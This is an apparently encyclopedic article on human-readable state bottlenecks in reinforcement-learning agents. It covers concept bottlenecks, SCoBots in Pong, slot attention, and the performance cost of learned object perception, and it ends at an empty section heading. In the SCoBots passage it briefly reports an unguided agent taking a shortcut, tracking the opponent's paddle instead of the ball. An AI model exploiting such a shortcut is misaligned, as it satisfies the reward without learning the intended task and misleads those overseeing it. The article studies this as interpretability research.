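# Symbolic and object-centric state bottlenecks in agents and world models

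## What an explicit state bottleneck is

An explicit state bottleneck is a human-readable description of an artificial agent's situation, through which everything the agent observes must pass before it acts. In a video game, the description might be a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. For a household robot, it might be a set of true-or-false statements, such as "the cup is on the table" and "the drawer is shut". Neural-network agents usually have no such description and instead turn pixels into actions through layers of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. With a bottleneck, an overseer can, at least in principle, check the description against the scene and then follow the step from the description to the action.

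### Agents, policies and world models

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At every time step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$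 slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Real agents usually receive an observation, such as a camera frame, that shows only part of the state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore defines an internal state $z_t$ for the agent. The agent chooses $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, sees a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and computes $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. In an ordinary deep network, $z_t$ is a vector of activations, which a state bottleneck replaces with a readable representation.

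An agent can learn a policy by trial and error alone, which is called model-free learning. It can also learn a world model, an approximate copy of the environment, and use it to plan. The world model is a pair of functions $(\hat T, \hat R)$ that predict the next state and the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both approaches.

### The formal definition

The word "bottleneck" comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network that grades knee arthritis and lets a radiologist test, for example, whether the grade would change if there were no bone spur. One layer is reduced to ten units, each trained to match the radiologists' value for one clinical variable, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs or calcification. The rest of the network receives only these ten numbers, so a radiologist can overwrite a wrong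 value and see how the grade changes. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, where the root mean square error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On a task of telling 200 bird species apart, it raised the error rate from 17.5% to 19.9%.

Carried over to agents, the definition reads as follows. Let $x$ be the observation, let an encoder $g$ map it to a state $z = g(x)$, and let a policy $f$ map the state to an action:

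$$a = f(g(x)).$$

If the policy is stochastic, the bottleneck requires $p(a \mid x, z) = p(a \mid z)$, meaning that once $z$ is known, the observation adds nothing to a prediction of the action. One easily tested consequence is that two observations with the same $z$ must give the same action probabilities, however different the images look.

The equation alone is a weak requirement, because it holds trivially if $g$ copies the pixels into $z$. So $z$ must also be readable and accurate, since a variable called "ball position" is of little use to an overseer if it is wrong half the time. Even a correctly wired bottleneck can have leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that real-valued concept scores can let through information beyond the concepts themselves.

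Several designs look like bottlenecks but do not meet the definition. A network can output readable concepts on one branch and the action on another, but Koh and colleagues point out that editing the concepts then has no effect on the output. A network can also feed both the concepts *and* the raw input into the last stage, which leaves a side channel from input to output. Agents often have memory, which can create a side channel that image classifiers do not have. If a hidden memory vector is carried from one step to the next alongside $z$, earlier pixels can still affect the action without passing through $z$. For an agent with memory, the definition must therefore also require that everything the agent remembers be part of the readable state, so that $z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$.

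### In the policy, in the world model, or in both

A bottleneck in the policy gives the chain $x \to z \to a$. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), a concept predictor turns the observation $x$ into a string $z$ of answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Paddle Location > 0?", and the policy chooses the action $a$ from $z$ alone.

When the bottleneck is in the world model instead, the encoder produces $z$ and the model predicts $(z, a) \to (z', r)$, the next state and the reward, so a person can read the model's forecast. For example, the Contrastive Structured World Model of Kipf and colleagues, described in the survey *World Models* (2026), learns one vector per object and predicts how the vectors change. Whether the forecast explains the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent uses it. A planner that searches only through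 predicted states bases its actions on states a person can read. If a separate network picks actions straight from pixels and the world model only supplied its training data, a person can read the forecasts but not how the network chooses its actions.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduces ObjectZero, which has the bottleneck in both its world model and its policy. A frozen encoder turns each image into a set of object vectors, and separate networks use these vectors to predict the next vectors, the reward, the value of the situation and the policy.

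### Discrete, divided into objects, named

Papers tend to use "symbolic", "object-centric" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably for all of these states, which obscures the differences between three logically independent properties. A state is discrete if its variables take values from a finite list. It is divided into objects if it has one entry per thing in the scene. It is named if every variable has a stated meaning.

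The Go-playing agents of *Prism* (2026) have a discrete state without objects or named concepts. The encoder assigns each board position a single numbered concept, which the agent uses to choose its move. Concept C16 covers 15.4% of positions. When the experimenters replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random legal ones, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%, though some of that fall must come from playing at random that often. C16 plainly matters, but a reader can't tell from the label what makes a position C16.

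ObjectZero's state is the opposite case. It has a vector, called a slot, for each object, but the numbers in a slot are continuous and have no names or individual meanings. A person may still be able to work out that a certain slot follows the ball.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a state that has named variables but lacks the other properties. Its program drives a simulated car using the recent history of 29 sensors. The acceleration rule uses only two of them, TrackPos (the car's distance from the middle of the track) and RPM (the engine speed). If TrackPos is within 0.001 of zero, a standard feedback formula steers the RPM reading towards 0.44; otherwise the target is 0.40. The state is a handful of continuous readings with no objects, but it is still the most readable of these three examples, because a person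 can see that the program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is in the middle of the track.

Some names for variables are also better supported than others. Koh and colleagues fixed theirs before training and trained each unit to match its name. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which studies teams of agents in a combat game, adds names after training. The system learns concept slots without any annotation, and the researchers then label each slot by the input feature that dominates it, so slot C2 becomes "Enemy unit 1 tracking". They also forced individual slots on or off during play. Over ten episodes per setting, the effects on the team differed a good deal from slot to slot, which is evidence that the slots influence behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the labels, which are hypotheses about what each slot does.

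### Pong, from pixels to a rule

The video game Pong, which has two paddles and a ball, is a simple example of the whole chain. The usual input for an Atari agent goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to grey, reduces it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses a stack of that shape, which contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

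An ordinary deep agent maps these numbers to an action in one network. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the job into three functions and named the result Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots:

$$\text{frames} \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \text{objects} \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \text{relations} \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} \text{action}.$$

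The object detector $\omega$ lists the objects on the screen. Leaving aside the score display, Pong has three: the player's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. For each object, the detector gives a class name, the current and previous coordinates, and a few other properties such as size and colour. Counting only the coordinates, this reduces 28,224 numbers to 12.

The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed list of functions to those objects, including distance along each axis, speed and velocity. A user chooses the list and can add to it. Atari measures vertical position in pixels from the top of the screen. Suppose the player's paddle is at 100, and the ball was at 116 one step ago and is now at 120. Then the vertical distance from paddle to ball is 20 pixels, and the ball is moving down at 4 pixels per step.

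The action selector $\rho$ is a decision tree, which makes a series of comparisons to choose an action. In Pong, a sensible branch could move the 16-pixel-tall paddle down if the ball is more than 8 pixels below it. This rule and the positions above are made up for illustration. Delfosse and colleagues published a branch for a skiing game that steers right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. They first train small neural networks, which are easier to train than trees, and then use an extraction algorithm to copy each network's behaviour into a tree.

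The middle stage matters even though positions already determine distances, because a tree of this kind compares one variable at a time with a threshold and cannot subtract one position from another. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents got worse on six of nine games, while agents with a neural action selector got noticeably worse on only one. A neural network can recompute the distances internally, where the overseer cannot see them.

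SCoBots satisfy the formal definition at two stages, the objects and the relations. Plain object properties can skip the relation stage, but they are also readable, so no hidden information reaches the action selector. An earlier multi-agent design by Zabounidis and colleagues had an optional extra layer that passes unnamed information to the action selector, which Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left out.

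In Pong, the constraint did not visibly hurt performance. SCoBots with human guidance averaged 17.5 points and the deep agent 16.4, compared with −20.7 for a random player and 14.6 for a human. The trees also showed that, without guidance, the agent took a shortcut and followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. These results don't test perception, though, because the object list came from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions out of the game's memory. The agent never had to find the ball among 28,224 pixel values. Learning to extract the objects from the image is a separate and harder problem.

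### Origins

The earliest work used objects. Saulières lists relational reinforcement learning, in which agents reason over objects and relations, with a reference from 2001. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) then defined object-oriented MDPs, where each object belongs to a class with fixed attributes and the state is the union of all the objects' attribute values. Its running example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with 26 wall objects, where an agent that learns what happens when it drives into one wall has learned it for all of them. Seven yes-or-no terms, such as whether there is a wall to the north or whether the passenger is in the taxi, capture everything that determines an action's effect, so 1001001 is a complete and readable summary. This state is discrete, divided into objects and named, and the agent doesn't have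 to learn it because the formalism starts from attributes that the agent can perceive directly. In 2018, Verma and colleagues made the policy the readable part by searching for short programs that imitate a neural network; their sensor readings were also supplied ready-made. Concept bottlenecks were applied to agents a few years later, first in teams of agents (Grupen and colleagues, 2022; Zabounidis and colleagues, 2023) and then in SCoBots (2024). *CDE* (2025) criticizes this line of work because somebody has to define the concepts in advance, and the right ones may differ from one environment to the next.

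### What can be inspected, and what is lost

Inspecting such an agent requires understanding both $z$ and $f$, and a readable $z$ does not make $f$ readable. If an agent feeds a clear list of objects into a large neural network, an overseer knows what information the agent had but not how it used that information. This is true of SCoBots until the decision tree replaces the network.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that reducing a rich input to a few expert-chosen concepts may discard information that the concepts do not capture. For models that divide a scene into objects, the *World Models* survey notes that the computation needed to model pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and that the approach assumes the world divides cleanly into objects. A maze does not divide this way, which is why Delfosse and colleagues name *MsPacman*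 as a game that needs more than their object lists.

Raman and colleagues put a formula on the loss. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in value, for any one action, between two situations that the concepts fail to tell apart. Then the best policy on those concepts falls short of the best policy overall by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Their toy example has four states in a ring. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, states 2 and 4 give none, and the agent can go left, go right or stay. If the only concept is "the number is even", the agent has all the information it needs to stay on odd states and move on even ones, and it collects 9.5 on average, which is the maximum. If the only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4 and has to treat them alike, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay and collects 9.1.

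So the wrong concept lowers the return by about 0.4. A discount of 0.9 reproduces both published figures. With that discount, $\epsilon$ is 1.9 and the bound allows a loss of 380, even though no policy in this world can collect more than 10. The bound is useful when $\epsilon$ is zero or very close to it, because it then guarantees that the concepts leave out nothing that matters for the decision. Otherwise it is far too loose to be informative, and the only way to find out how much a given bottleneck lowers the return is to train agents with and without it and compare them.

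## Choosing the state and extracting it from raw observations

Researchers have to decide what a readable state contains before they can measure how much it lowers an agent's return. Delfosse and colleagues gave their SCoBots, the Atari agents from the Pong example, a general set of features to draw on. It includes the object properties, axis distances and speeds from that example, as well as each object's orientation. For pairs of objects, it also includes the straight-line distance, the midpoint, and the point on one object's path nearest to the other.

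For the guided agents, the researchers shortened this list by hand for each game. They dropped the raw colour values and the straight-line distance in all nine games. They kept the point on the path only for Tennis and the midpoint only for Skiing. Colour would have to be restored for MsPacman, where it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. The vocabulary therefore contains a good deal of the designers' knowledge about each game.

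### When a vocabulary is sufficient

A state is sufficient for prediction if, once the state and the action are known, the rest of the observation history adds nothing to a forecast of the reward and the next state:

$$p(r_t, z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = p(r_t, z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Sufficiency is a condition on the content of $z$, unlike the bottleneck condition, which concerns how the agent's components are connected. If $z$ is sufficient, the best policy that takes only $z$ as input does as well as the best policy with access to everything.

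Suppose a Pong state lists only current positions, and the ball is 120 pixels from the top of the screen. At a vertical speed of 4 pixels per step, the ball will be at 124 next if it is moving down and at 116 if it is moving up. The state is therefore not enough to predict the ball's next position. Adding the ball's previous position supplies the missing direction and speed, which is why SCoBots keep a short position history.

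Outside toy cases, a researcher can test the state vocabulary by training two predictors and comparing their errors on fresh episodes. One receives only the state and the action, and the other also receives the raw frames. If the second has lower error, the vocabulary lacks information that helps prediction. Equal errors are weaker evidence that the vocabulary is complete, because the second predictor may have failed to find the missing information.

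A missing variable can also make an object appear to move for no reason. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Cardone, Ghisolfo and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers a rule for each kind of motion it observes in Pong and the brick-breaking game Arkanoid. When the state included key presses, the system inferred that the up key changes a paddle's vertical coordinate by −2 per step, but without them it found no rule for the paddles.

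An agent can sometimes play well from a state that isn't sufficient. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the Pong state, and the resulting agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that kept the full state. Without that paddle, the state doesn't determine whether the opponent will return a shot. But the opponent's height has a 99.6% correlation with the ball's, so the ball's position contains almost all of the same information as long as the opponent keeps following the ball.

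Mazes are a harder case because *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) defines objects as small elements that the player can interact with, which leaves the walls of *MsPacman* in the background. If a ghost is 10 pixels from the player, the danger depends on whether a wall stands between them, but the object list doesn't include walls. Because the walls don't move, an agent can learn by trial and error where it can't go, but that knowledge is then in the policy's weights, where an overseer can't read it. *OCAtari* suggests giving the agent the image frames as well as the object list, which would supply the walls but also open a side channel for everything else in the picture.

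### How relations multiply

A scene with $n$ objects has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Recording the horizontal and vertical distance for each pair adds $n(n-1)$ numbers to the state, which is 6 for the three objects in Pong and 380 for a scene with 20. Every further pairwise relation adds more. An overseer can read six distances at a glance but can't keep track of 380 while a game is running.

SCoBots limit the growth by keeping only the $k$ objects of a class nearest to the player. With $k = 4$ and a single class, the player and its neighbours make five objects and 20 distances. The agent then gets no information about the fifth-nearest object, which may be the most relevant one.

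The number of objects also varies during a game, while a policy network takes an input of fixed length. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a fix in which the designer sets a maximum number of objects per class. The software sorts the detected objects by their distance to a key object such as the player, discards any excess, and fills the places of missing objects with zeros. This makes zeros ambiguous, since a vertical distance of zero can mean that two objects are level or that one is absent.

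Despite this growth, relations are worth keeping in a readable agent rather than leaving the policy to work with positions. In the removal test, taking them out hurt tree policies on six of nine games, but noticeably hurt neural policies only on Seaquest.

A rough calculation for Pong shows that a decision tree needs many more comparisons when its state lacks relations between objects. The paddle's vertical position ranges from 34 to 190. A tree that sees only raw positions could approximate the rule "move down if the ball is more than 8 pixels below the paddle" by dividing that range into ten strips of about 16 pixels, each with its own threshold for the ball. This takes 19 comparisons, and the boundary is still off by up to 8 pixels, half the paddle's height. If the state includes the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, the tree can represent the rule exactly with one comparison.

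### Reading the objects from the game's memory

Most published symbolic Atari agents skip perception and read objects from the simulated console's memory, usually with OCAtari. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, but the meaning of each byte differs between games. To decode the bytes, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and trained agents play while a simple colour-based detector tracked the objects on the screen. They looked for bytes that correlated with the tracked positions and changed individual bytes to see what moved. The resulting memory reader covers 44 games and runs about 50 times faster than the colour-based detector.

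Reading objects from the console's memory saves a lot of computation, but it complicates every comparison with an agent that plays from pixels. The pixel agent has to learn both to interpret the image and to act from the same reward signal, while the symbolic agent starts with correctly labelled objects. The memory reader also tracks objects that are missing from the image, such as ghosts in *MsPacman* while they blink out of view and objects hidden behind others. In the notation of the formal definition, the state is a function of the console's memory rather than the observation $x$. Grandien and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OCAtari, call the usual comparison with pixel agents unfair for this reason.

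A good score with objects read from memory still shows that the chosen state contains enough information to play the game well. In OCAtari's experiment, agents that received only the horizontal and vertical positions of moving objects from the last two frames did at least as well as pixel agents on eight games.

Scores also depend on the version of the Atari environment. In the newer environments, which repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the pixel agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained scored 790 in Kangaroo, and the guided SCoBots scored 4,050. In the older environments, the same pixel-based method scored 13,297. Only the two scores from the newer environments are comparable, and using the pixel score from the older literature would reverse the ranking.

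### Slot attention

An agent without access to the environment's memory has to find the objects in the image. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential way to do this without labels, in which a fixed number of slots compete for parts of the image.

A convolutional network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location. The algorithm then draws $K$ starting slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ at random from a single Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and spread. Next, it scores every location against every slot and converts the scores into shares:

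$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp\big(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)}.$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of each location add up to 1, and one slot can gain a larger share only if the others' combined share shrinks. If a location scores 2 with the first of two slots and 0 with the second, the first slot receives $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 88\%$ of it.

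Each slot then collects a weighted average of the locations it has won, using a third learned map $v$:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{m} A_{mj}} \, v(x_i).$$

A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, combines the old slot $s_j$ with $u_j$ to produce the new one. The algorithm repeats this cycle three times. After the first round, a slot may still cover parts of several objects, but from the second round on, the slots mostly settle on one object each.

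The model is trained to reconstruct the original image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a partial image and a mask, then combines them into a full picture, and training reduces the squared difference between this picture and the original. The model learns to divide the scene into objects without object labels, because doing so is an efficient way to redraw the scene from a few vectors.

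This worked very well on simple computer-generated scenes. Locatello and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which scores how well a grouping of pixels matches the correct one, from 0 for a random grouping to 100% for a perfect match. Slot attention scored 98.8% on scenes of up to six geometric solids and 91.3% on scenes of overlapping flat shapes. A version that replaced the competition with an ordinary network and a fixed slot order scored only about 60% on both. On a third dataset, of Tetris-like blocks, one of five training runs failed by dividing the images into stripes, and the published average of 99.5% excludes that run.

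A slot is not yet a readable entry. The numbers in it have no names, and because the starting slots are random, the ball may be assigned to slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next. Locatello and colleagues also tested a version that outputs named properties. It applies a small classifier, trained on labelled images, to every slot to predict the object's position, shape, material, colour and size. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each prediction with the label it fits best, so the order of the slots doesn't matter. This produces the kind of object list an overseer wants, but somebody has to label the training images.

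Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. *Learning Object-Centric Video Models by Contrasting Sets* (2020) attributes this difficulty to losses measured in pixels, which can make learning depend heavily on an object's size. This is a serious problem for an Atari agent. A 10-pixel object covers 0.03% of a 210 × 160 frame, so a model can leave it out, even if it is the ball, and still reconstruct the frame almost perfectly.

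Later slot models therefore reconstruct something other than pixels. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which made slots work on real photographs by reconstructing the features of a large pretrained vision network. But it sometimes put related objects into a single slot, and its fixed number of slots often did not suit the scene. If two enemies share a slot, an overseer may not be able to tell from the state which of them is approaching.

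### Models with a position built in

Some models give part of each object's description a fixed meaning from the start. SPACE, a model from 2020, lays a grid over the image and learns, for each cell, the probability that an object is present, the object's position, and a vector that encodes its appearance. A separate part of the model handles the background. Deep latent particles similarly represent a scene as a set of points, each with a position and a vector for the appearance around it. In both cases, an overseer can read the presence and position directly, but the appearance vector still needs a label.

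SPACE still struggled on Atari. *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer et al., 2022) tested it on eight games and found two kinds of error. In some games, including Pong, SPACE did not find the objects. In others, such as Space Invaders, it found them, but a simple classifier could not reliably tell one type of object from another using the appearance vectors SPACE gave them. An agent could then have an object's position without being able to tell whether the object was an enemy.

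Their remedy uses the fact that objects move and persist. An optical-flow algorithm, which estimates how pixels shift between frames, marks the moving regions, and an extra loss term pulls the model's positions towards them. A second term compares the objects in consecutive frames. If an object in the next frame is the nearest in position and the most similar in appearance, the model treats the two as the same object and learns to bring their vectors closer together and push all other pairs apart.

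With this training, SPACE's average F-score for object detection, which penalizes both missed and invented objects, rose from 38% to 85%. With the same additions, slot attention's ARI rose from 4% to 95%. Because the metrics differ, these scores do not show which model is better. The method depends on motion, since the optical-flow algorithm can't mark an object that never moves.

The OCAtari paper reports similar results on seven games. It counts a detection as correct if it lies within 5 pixels of the true centre. Plain SPACE averaged 31.5%, a version trained with motion cues 77.3%, and the memory reader 93.9%. The paper scores the memory reader against the colour-based detector, which sees only visible objects, so the memory reader's 6% shortfall is partly due to hidden objects that it correctly listed. The motion-trained model's scores varied much more between games, with 90.5% on *MsPacman*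 and 40.2% on *Tennis*.

### Detectors that learn from labels

If the designer knows in advance which objects matter, a supervised detector is the most direct solution. For their Pong and Arkanoid system, Cardone and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They trained it on artificial frames, which could be labeled automatically because the program that generated them set the position of each ball, paddle and brick. They then froze the network and passed its output to software that tracks the objects over time.

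The raw output was noisy, and objects sometimes vanished for a frame. A repair step uses the known shapes of the game pieces to correct malformed outlines and fill these gaps. The tracker keeps several interpretations until later frames rule some out. Cardone and colleagues report that segmentation was accurate enough for stable tracking but give no figure. In Arkanoid, their best agent using the resulting state needed about 2,500 episodes to reach a 100% win rate, while a reference agent that learned from pixels needed about 100. The symbolic agent also learned without the game's score, so the comparison does not show how much of the delay comes from the state.

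Only simple games provide labels without human annotation. A warehouse robot, for instance, would need people to annotate photographs of its surroundings, and the detector would recognize only the annotated classes.

### Have segmentation models solved the problem?

General segmentation models offer a way around this. They outline every object in an image, whatever its class, even when the image is unlike their training data. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that these models have largely achieved what slot methods set out to do. They compared two of the models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with three slot methods on two sets of artificial scenes made from about 1,000 scanned real objects. The harder set, Movi-E, has 11 to 23 objects per scene.

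The table gives the results on Movi-E. FG-ARI is the adjusted Rand index computed without the background. Mean best overlap is the average overlap between each true object and the predicted mask that matches it best, so it also measures how well the outlines fit.

| Method on Movi-E | FG-ARI | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 71.1 | 24.2 |
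| FT-DINOSAUR (slots, fine-tuned) | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models had never trained on these scenes, while FT-DINOSAUR had. They also did not all need a training set as large as SAM's 11 million images, since HQES learned from 151,000. These numbers give little reason to prefer slots for a designer who needs outlines of ordinary objects in 2025 or later.

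This evidence gives weaker support to the claim that object discovery is solved. HQES learned from images with annotated masks, so its success does not show that a system can discover objects without those annotations. Rubinstein and colleagues also did not test Atari sprites of a few pixels, which look nothing like scanned household objects.

They also found that choosing the right mask remains difficult. Their test task was to classify the main object in a picture with a misleading background by showing a classifier only the area inside one mask. On one of the harder benchmarks, HQES masks gave 78.5% accuracy and slot masks 71.5%. One of their two selection rules picks the mask for which the classifier gives the *correct* label the highest probability, which no deployed system could do because it requires knowing the answer. They use this rule to separate errors caused by bad masks from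 errors in choosing among good ones, and they conclude that the selection step is what needs work. An agent's designer faces a similar difficulty, because even a perfect set of outlines does not show which one is the ball and which are decoration.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text, can supply the missing object names. A designer can show the model one masked object and ask for its name, or skip the mask and ask whether a predicate such as "the cup is on the table" is true. Planning systems that invent their own predicates must also check them against an image. Small error rates compound across the predicates in a state. If each of 20 predicates is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole state is right only 36% of the time.

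Slot methods have since improved, and newer work evaluates them by how well an agent performs with them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on slots from different stages in the training of one encoder, SlotContrast, so that slot quality varied while the prediction network and the planner stayed the same. The main task was PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mean best overlap, then levelled off once the slots were good. The correlation does not isolate the effect of separating objects, because an encoder at a later stage of training may also be better in other ways.

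Nazirjonov and colleagues also report a result that is more useful to a designer. They explain why an earlier world model planned well with VideoSAUR, an older encoder that broke objects into pieces and mixed them with the background. With VideoSAUR alone, the success rate was 74.7%. It rose to 85.3% only when the model also received the agent's own position readings and learned to predict hidden slots from visible ones. SlotContrast reached 84.7% without either. The additions had made up for VideoSAUR's bad slots, so an overseer who saw only the success rate would not have noticed that the object state was poor.

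On a second task, in which a robot moves cubes in three dimensions, success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues warn that the standard slot metrics are less informative when the objects that matter are small. A world model that planned from pretrained image features without slots was about as robust to changed conditions as the one with slots. SlotContrast builds its slots from the same kind of pretrained features, so much of the slot model's robustness probably comes from the pretrained network that slot methods now rely on.

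### What perception costs the agent

To estimate how much perception errors reduce performance, Delfosse and colleagues corrupted the object lists of their SCoBots. They gave each detection a 5% chance of failing and added random noise to every position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. Neural agents trained on these lists learned policies comparable to the originals on every game except Kangaroo, perhaps partly because Kangaroo has many objects. If detections fail independently, all three objects in Pong are detected in 86% of frames, but all the objects in a 20-object scene are detected in only 36%.

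The test did not include decision trees, which could well be more sensitive to noise. The distance between two objects includes the noise in both positions, so its standard deviation is $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ pixels. If a hypothetical rule moves the paddle down when the ball is more than 8 pixels below it, and the true distance is 12 pixels, noise pushes the reading below the threshold about 17% of the time. A neural network can reduce this error by combining inputs with overlapping information, but a tree with a single comparison at that point cannot.

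Random noise is also a milder test than a real detector, whose errors tend to repeat in the same situations. Grandien and colleagues built the full pipeline without reading objects from memory. SPACE with the motion training finds the objects, a clustering step sorts them into classes by appearance, and a tracker links them between frames. Next come the relation stage and a neural policy, which an extraction algorithm turns into if-then rules. The table shows the average score over five episodes for two of the configurations they tried, both with a two-layer policy network. A person had pruned the features for Pong, while the Boxing agent kept them all.

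| Agent | Pong (pruned) | Boxing (unpruned) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, true objects | 19.0 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 3.9 |
| Neural policy, learned objects | 16.8 ± 2.3 | 65.0 ± 11.3 |
| Rule set, true objects | 15.0 ± 3.0 | 91.2 ± 7.7 |
| Rule set, learned objects | 14.4 ± 2.6 | 51.8 ± 8.2 |
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Random play | −20.7 | 0.1 |

In Pong, learned perception lowered the neural policy's score by 2.2 points, about as much as the spread between episodes, and left it level with the pixel agent. The agent with learned objects and rules scored 2 points below the pixel agent, a small loss in exchange for being fully readable.

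The results for Boxing are much less encouraging. Learned perception alone lowered the score by 28 points. Replacing the network with rules lowered it by fewer than 2 points when the objects were correct, but by a further 13.2 points when perception was learned. The total loss of 41.2 points was well above the sum of the two separate losses. Grandien and colleagues attribute such losses to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next. The noise test had not revealed this problem, because its neural agents coped well with noise in Boxing.

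The detection scores didn't predict this result either. Boxing had the best detection score of the games that Grandien and colleagues tested, while the Pong detector often missed the ball. Counting correctly found objects treats all errors alike, but a boxer may constantly need the exact distance to the opponent, while a Pong player has time to recover when the detector misses the ball. This explanation is a guess, and the published scores don't test it.

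The Pong result is also the best of four configurations. In the other three, the rule set with learned objects scored between −7.6 and −3.2, far below the pixel agent. With the larger network, pruning the features raised the score from −7.6 to 14.4. In Boxing, the same kind of pruning lowered the score from 51.8 to 37.8. The hand-made choice of features therefore affected the final score as strongly as the quality of the detector did.

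Perception was worst in Skiing, where the detector labelled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a policy on that game because its delayed rewards already make it hard to learn, so the effect on the score is unknown. For an overseer, this kind of error is worse than a missing object, because the state lists a player where there is a tree, and every distance computed from that entry is readable but wrong.

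## Learning a policy over the state

An agent with a perfect list of objects still needs a rule for turning that list into an action. A neural network can learn such a rule easily, but an overseer can't follow its computation. Researchers have therefore tried to make the policy readable, as a decision tree, a set of logic rules, a short program or a state machine. Saulières surveyed papers up to 2024 and counted 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train an opaque policy first and then fit a readable copy to it. In half of those 34, the copy is a decision tree.

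### Why programs are hard to train

A neural policy $\pi_\theta$ has numerical weights $\theta$, and a small change in a weight slightly changes the probability of each action. Policy-gradient methods exploit this. They let the agent play and estimate how the expected return $J$ changes with the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)\Big],$$

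where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. Moving the weights in this direction makes actions that led to high returns more likely.

Gradient-based training gets no useful signal from the rule "move down if the ball is more than 8 pixels below the paddle". Atari positions are whole numbers of pixels, so raising the threshold from 8 to 8.3 changes no action, and the slope is zero. Raising it to 9 abruptly changes the action for a ball exactly 9 pixels below the paddle. The choice of variable is even less smooth, because there is no intermediate rule between testing the ball's height and testing the opponent's.

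Without a gradient, a learner has to try out programs by playing whole games and comparing their returns. A tree with seven comparisons, each using one of 12 coordinates and one of 10 thresholds, can take $120^7$ forms, or about 360 trillion, not counting the choice of actions at its leaves.

A good decision tree can be hard to find even when it is very small. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree to balance a pole on a moving cart by copying a neural network. The tree scored the full 200 points with a single comparison and two possible actions. A method that learned a tree directly from reward reached 104 points after 200,000 practice runs.

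### Copying a network into a tree

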